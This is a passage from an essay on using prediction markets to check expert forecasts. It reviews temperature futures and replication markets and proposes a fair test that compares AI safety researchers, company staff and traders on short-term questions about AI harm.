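| Forecasters' shared beliefs | Probably towards higher risk | 42% of tournament experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, against 9% of superforecasters | **No**, for researchers from the same community |
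| AI shareholders who hedge | Raises prices on disasters, lowers prices on AI booms | A 1% belief can support a bid of 5.7 cents in the example above | **Mostly**, unless the researcher also owns AI shares |
| Managers compared with an index | None; slows corrections | Unknown | **Yes** |
| Pension funds that need long-term bonds | Lowers real interest rates | Unknown, but Britain borrowed for 50 years at −2.4% | **Yes** |
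| Company insiders | Usually towards the truth | About $309,000 of suspicious bets before one OpenAI launch | **Partly**; insiders share their employer's stake |
| Manipulators | Whichever way they choose, but exaggerating a small risk is cheaper | Still visible after 60 days on Manifold | **No**, if the manipulator also funds the researcher |

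## When have market prices checked experts successfully, and what would a fair test for AI look like?

Traders have checked experts' work with some success in at least two fields, climate science and social science. The climate case resembles the AI one, because some American politicians accuse climate scientists of exaggerating the danger they study. But people who win a bet on next month's temperature can spend the money, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

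### Betting on a warmer summer

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange lists contracts on how hot or cold a month will be at certain American airports. The summer contracts count *cooling degree days*, which measure how far each day's average temperature rises above 65°F. A day that averages 85°F adds 20 to the month's total. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 makes $600 if the month ends at 330. The winter contracts count *heating degree days*, which measure how far the daily average falls below 65°F. Energy companies use the winter contracts to insure against a mild winter, when they sell less fuel, and speculators bet on them.

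Schlenker and Taylor (2019), in *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, compared the prices of these contracts in eight cities with the projections of 21 climate models and with thermometer readings at the same airports. They later extended the data to cover 2001 to 2020. They used prices from four weeks before each month began. Beyond about two weeks, weather forecasts are no better than the seasonal average, so these prices reflect what traders think a typical July, for example, is like now.

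The summer contracts rose by an average of 2.4 degree days a year, which adds up to about $1,000 per contract over the two decades. Thermometer readings showed a rise of about 3 a year. The winter contracts fell by 1 a year, and the readings showed a fall of 2. Neither difference between prices and readings is statistically significant, and the models projected similar trends.

This is good evidence against the charge that the models exaggerated warming over this period. If summers hadn't been getting hotter, anyone who knew it could have sold a contract in 2020 for about $1,000 more than it was likely to pay, and enough of these sales would have pushed the price down. The traders had no research grants to protect, and they would have lost money by trading on exaggerated forecasts.

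The traders weren't an independent source of knowledge about the climate, though. They had probably learned from the scientists, since prices followed the models' smooth path instead of the ups and downs of recent weather. Around 2007 they also began to expect colder Februaries in the northeast. Climatologists had just published new research on the polar vortex, a mass of Arctic air that sometimes spills south. The older models didn't include this effect, and measured temperatures haven't clearly shown it. Traders therefore seem to have followed the science even where it predicted cooling, and perhaps trusted it too much.

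Few people trade these contracts a month ahead, and some of the recorded prices were just the last price carried forward. When Schlenker and Taylor dropped the weeks in which a price hadn't moved, they lost about half their data, but the trends barely changed. Chincarini (2009), in *No Chills or Burns from Temperature Surprises*, also found that the market was efficient despite thin trading, but that prices included sizeable payments for bearing risk. A payment that stays the same from year to year shifts every price equally, so it doesn't affect the trend.

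The prices cover only the near future. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out that investors might accept the warming they can already see and still doubt the more extreme long-term projections. They might also disagree with scientists about what is causing the warming.

### Betting on other people's experiments

The temperature traders agreed with the experts. In social science, traders have often bet against published findings and been right.

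In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues asked psychologists to bet on whether 44 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The researchers ran two rounds, with 47 active traders in one and 45 in the other, and gave each person $100 to bet over two weeks. Nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to carry out. A final price above 50 cents counted as a prediction of success.

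Scientists finished 41 of the replications, and only 16 findings held up. The traders were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. In a survey the same people took before trading began, the average answer was right 58% of the time. The original researchers' careers depended on these findings, so this is close to what Hanson hoped betting would do for science.

*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) covers repeats of 18 economics experiments, again with a market. In the market on 21 social-science studies mentioned earlier, traders were right about 18, according to Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combines these three projects with a fourth, Many Labs 2. The table also includes a later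 set of 28 replications from *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026).

| Project | Findings | Held up | Average final price | Traders right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56 cents | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75 cents | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64 cents | 75% | 67% |
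| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63 cents | 86% | 86% |
| **The four combined** | **103** | **49%** | **63 cents** | **73%** | **66%** |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 70 cents | 64% | 64% |

(The psychology row leaves out one finding that had no survey answers.)

Trading added only a little to what a survey could have revealed. The traders were right about 73% of the time and the survey 66%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the traders' probabilities were closer to the outcomes on average. Judging studies by their p-values alone would have worked as often as trading. Original results with a p-value of 0.005 or less held up 74% of the time, compared with 28% for weaker results, so anyone who had trusted the strong results and doubted the rest would also have been right about 73% of the time.

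The averages are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a market as a benchmark. Across the four projects, the average price was 63 cents and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Someone who compared the survey with the market would have found a gap of 2 points and concluded that the researchers were well calibrated, even though both averages were at least 12 points too high. The traders and the survey respondents were the same people, so they made the same mistake, and it became visible only when the replication results came in. Some of this error may come from the replications themselves, because two of the projects could have missed effects that were real but small.

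Later results have been mixed. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between prices and outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the combined data, and it was close to zero in the first of their two rounds. With so few findings, that could be bad luck. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with structured group discussions. The market was right 73% of the time, the same as in the combined data, and the discussion groups were right 68% of the time, but only 37 replications were available to check them. The two methods were equally good at ranking findings that replicated above those that didn't.

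Traders did badly when they bet on new experiments instead of repeats of old ones. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* reports that 39 people bet on 22 hypotheses, and that neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well. Forecasting the next ten years of AI is more like betting on a new experiment, because forecasters have no earlier trial to consult, unlike traders betting on a replication, who can read the original study.

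### What the successful checks have in common

The temperature and replication markets both had a measurable outcome, a fairly short wait, winnings that people could use, and a market and experts predicting the same quantity. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* explains why many scientific questions lack the first two. Prediction markets work best when someone can settle the bet objectively on a set date, but scientists usually come to accept a theory gradually, without a single event that proves it.

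| | Measurable outcome | Short wait | Usable winnings | Same quantity on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature contracts | Yes, from airport thermometers | Yes, about two months | Yes | Yes |
| Replication markets | Yes, from a new experiment | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Near-term AI capabilities | Yes, from published tests | Yes, with a deadline within two years | Yes | Yes, if everyone gets the same wording |
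| Explosive growth from AI | Yes, from GDP figures | No, for most forecasts | Partly, because rich winners need the money less | Not with bonds, whose yields change for many other reasons |
| Extinction from AI | Yes, but nobody would be left to record it | No | No | Not with bonds |

Questions about near-term capabilities can meet all four conditions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks how long a software task an AI will be able to complete by the end of the year.

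Shortening the deadline wouldn't make the growth question a better test of long-term forecasts. Traders could bet on whether the economy will grow by 30% within two years, but nearly everyone would say no, including many people who expect such growth by 2045. As with the temperature contracts, we could learn little about the distant future from agreement about the near future. Traders who bet on extinction and won couldn't use their winnings, whatever the deadline.

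A fair test therefore has to use short-term questions, and some of them should be about harm. If the questions covered only technical progress, safety researchers and company staff might both have reasons to exaggerate it, and comparing the two groups' forecasts would not reveal the bias. A better question would be whether an official inquiry will find, by the end of 2028, that an AI agent caused at least $1 billion of damage, because safety funders might prefer a high probability and AI companies a low one.

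### Comparing researchers, company staff and traders

The organiser of a fair test would first publish the questions, the rules for settling them and the planned analysis, so that nobody could later pick out the questions that made one group look bad. Researchers with safety funding, company staff and traders would then all answer identically worded questions, each of which would settle within two years. The researchers and company staff could fill in a survey and be paid for accuracy, since surveys did nearly as well as markets at predicting which studies would replicate. The market should be open to outsiders, so that its traders don't simply share the researchers' mistakes.

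A fair test needn't be expensive. The traders in the psychology markets had only about $9,000 between them. Some AI questions would cost more to settle, such as those that need a laboratory trial, but the organiser wouldn't have to settle all of them. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 researchers bet on 41 studies but repeated only 26: the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others picked at random. Ten of the top 12 held up, compared with four of the bottom 12. Because any study might be chosen, traders had a reason to bet carefully on all of them.

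The organiser would calculate each group's benchmark gap and subtract one from the other. Identical wording removes the difference in the question, and both gaps contain the same pricing distortion, so two of the four parts of the gap cancel:

**researchers' gap − staff's gap = difference in funding bias + difference in information**

Suppose the test has 40 questions about harm, and everyone has the same information. People with no stake would give the questions an average probability of 20%. Traders buy some of the contracts as insurance, which raises the average price to 24 cents. The researchers say 30%, because their funding raises their estimates by 10 points, and the company staff say 15%, because their funding lowers their estimates by 5 points.

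| | Researchers | Company staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Actual funding bias | +10 | −5 | 15 points |
| Gap if the price is 24 cents | +6 | −9 | 15 points |
| Gap if the price is 16 cents | +14 | −1 | 15 points |

With the price at 24 cents, the researchers look less biased than they are and the staff look more biased. If something pushed the price down to 16 cents instead, the opposite would happen. The difference between the groups is 15 points in both cases.

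Subtracting one group's gap from the other's cancels the price along with its distortion, since 30 − 15 is 15 whatever the contracts cost. If both groups answer on the same day, the organiser could compare them without a market. The market helps when they answer at different times. Suppose the staff reply a month late, after an accident that adds 6 points to everyone's estimates and to the price. They now say 21%, so a direct comparison shows a difference of only 9 points. But the price has risen from 24 to 30 cents, so the staff's gap is still −9 and the difference between the gaps is still 15. This comparison assumes the pricing distortion hasn't changed in the meantime.

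The 15-point gap doesn't show which group is biased, since the researchers might be right and the staff 15 points too low. The outcomes can help once the questions settle. If 8 of the 40 events happen, or 20%, then the researchers were probably too high and the staff too low. But luck would typically move that share by about 6 points in either direction with 40 unrelated questions, and by more with AI questions, because one bad accident could settle several of them at once. With 400 unrelated questions, the typical error would fall to 2 points, but the organiser would probably need to repeat the test for several years to collect that many.

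### What company staff know

The test fails if company staff know something important that the others don't. Suppose funding has no effect on anyone's answers. The researchers say 20%, but the staff have watched a new safeguard halve the number of accidents in internal tests, so they say 10%. With the price at 24 cents, the gaps are −4 and −14 points. The 10-point difference looks like funding bias, but it comes entirely from what the staff know about the safeguard.

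Private information can also hide a bias. If the staff had instead found a flaw that raised the chance of harm to 30%, but understated that chance by 10 points, they would report 20%, the same as the researchers.

The replication projects dealt with this by excluding people with inside knowledge. An AI test can't exclude company staff, because it needs their answers. Staff could answer questions about rival companies' products, which they know less about, but they might like those products to look dangerous. A better approach is to ask everyone again after the company publishes its test results. If the researchers and traders move towards the staff's earlier answer, the staff probably knew more. If the difference remains, bias becomes more likely, though the groups may still interpret the same results differently.

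### Who takes which job

The test can also fail because people choose employers who share their views. Suppose half of all AI researchers think the chance of harm is 30%, half think it is 10%, and their answers don't depend on who pays them. If the more worried half make up 80% of those who take safety grants and 20% of those who join AI companies, the first group's average is 26% and the second's is 14%. The test would show a 12-point difference that pay didn't cause. Publishing more test results might not remove this difference, because the two groups disagreed before they were hired.

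The organiser could instead survey people before they take a job and again two years later. Suppose estimates rose from 26% to 30% among those who went into safety research and fell from 14% to 13% among those who joined companies, while the market price stayed the same. The groups would be 17 points apart, but 12 of those points existed before anyone was hired. This method would miss people who had already adjusted their views to get the job.

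A lottery would be a more convincing test. A safety funder with more good applicants than money could choose among them at random, then ask the winners and losers the same questions two years later. The two groups would start out with similar views on average, so a large difference between them would probably be due to the grant. That difference would still include the effect of anything the winners had learned from two years of studying AI risk.
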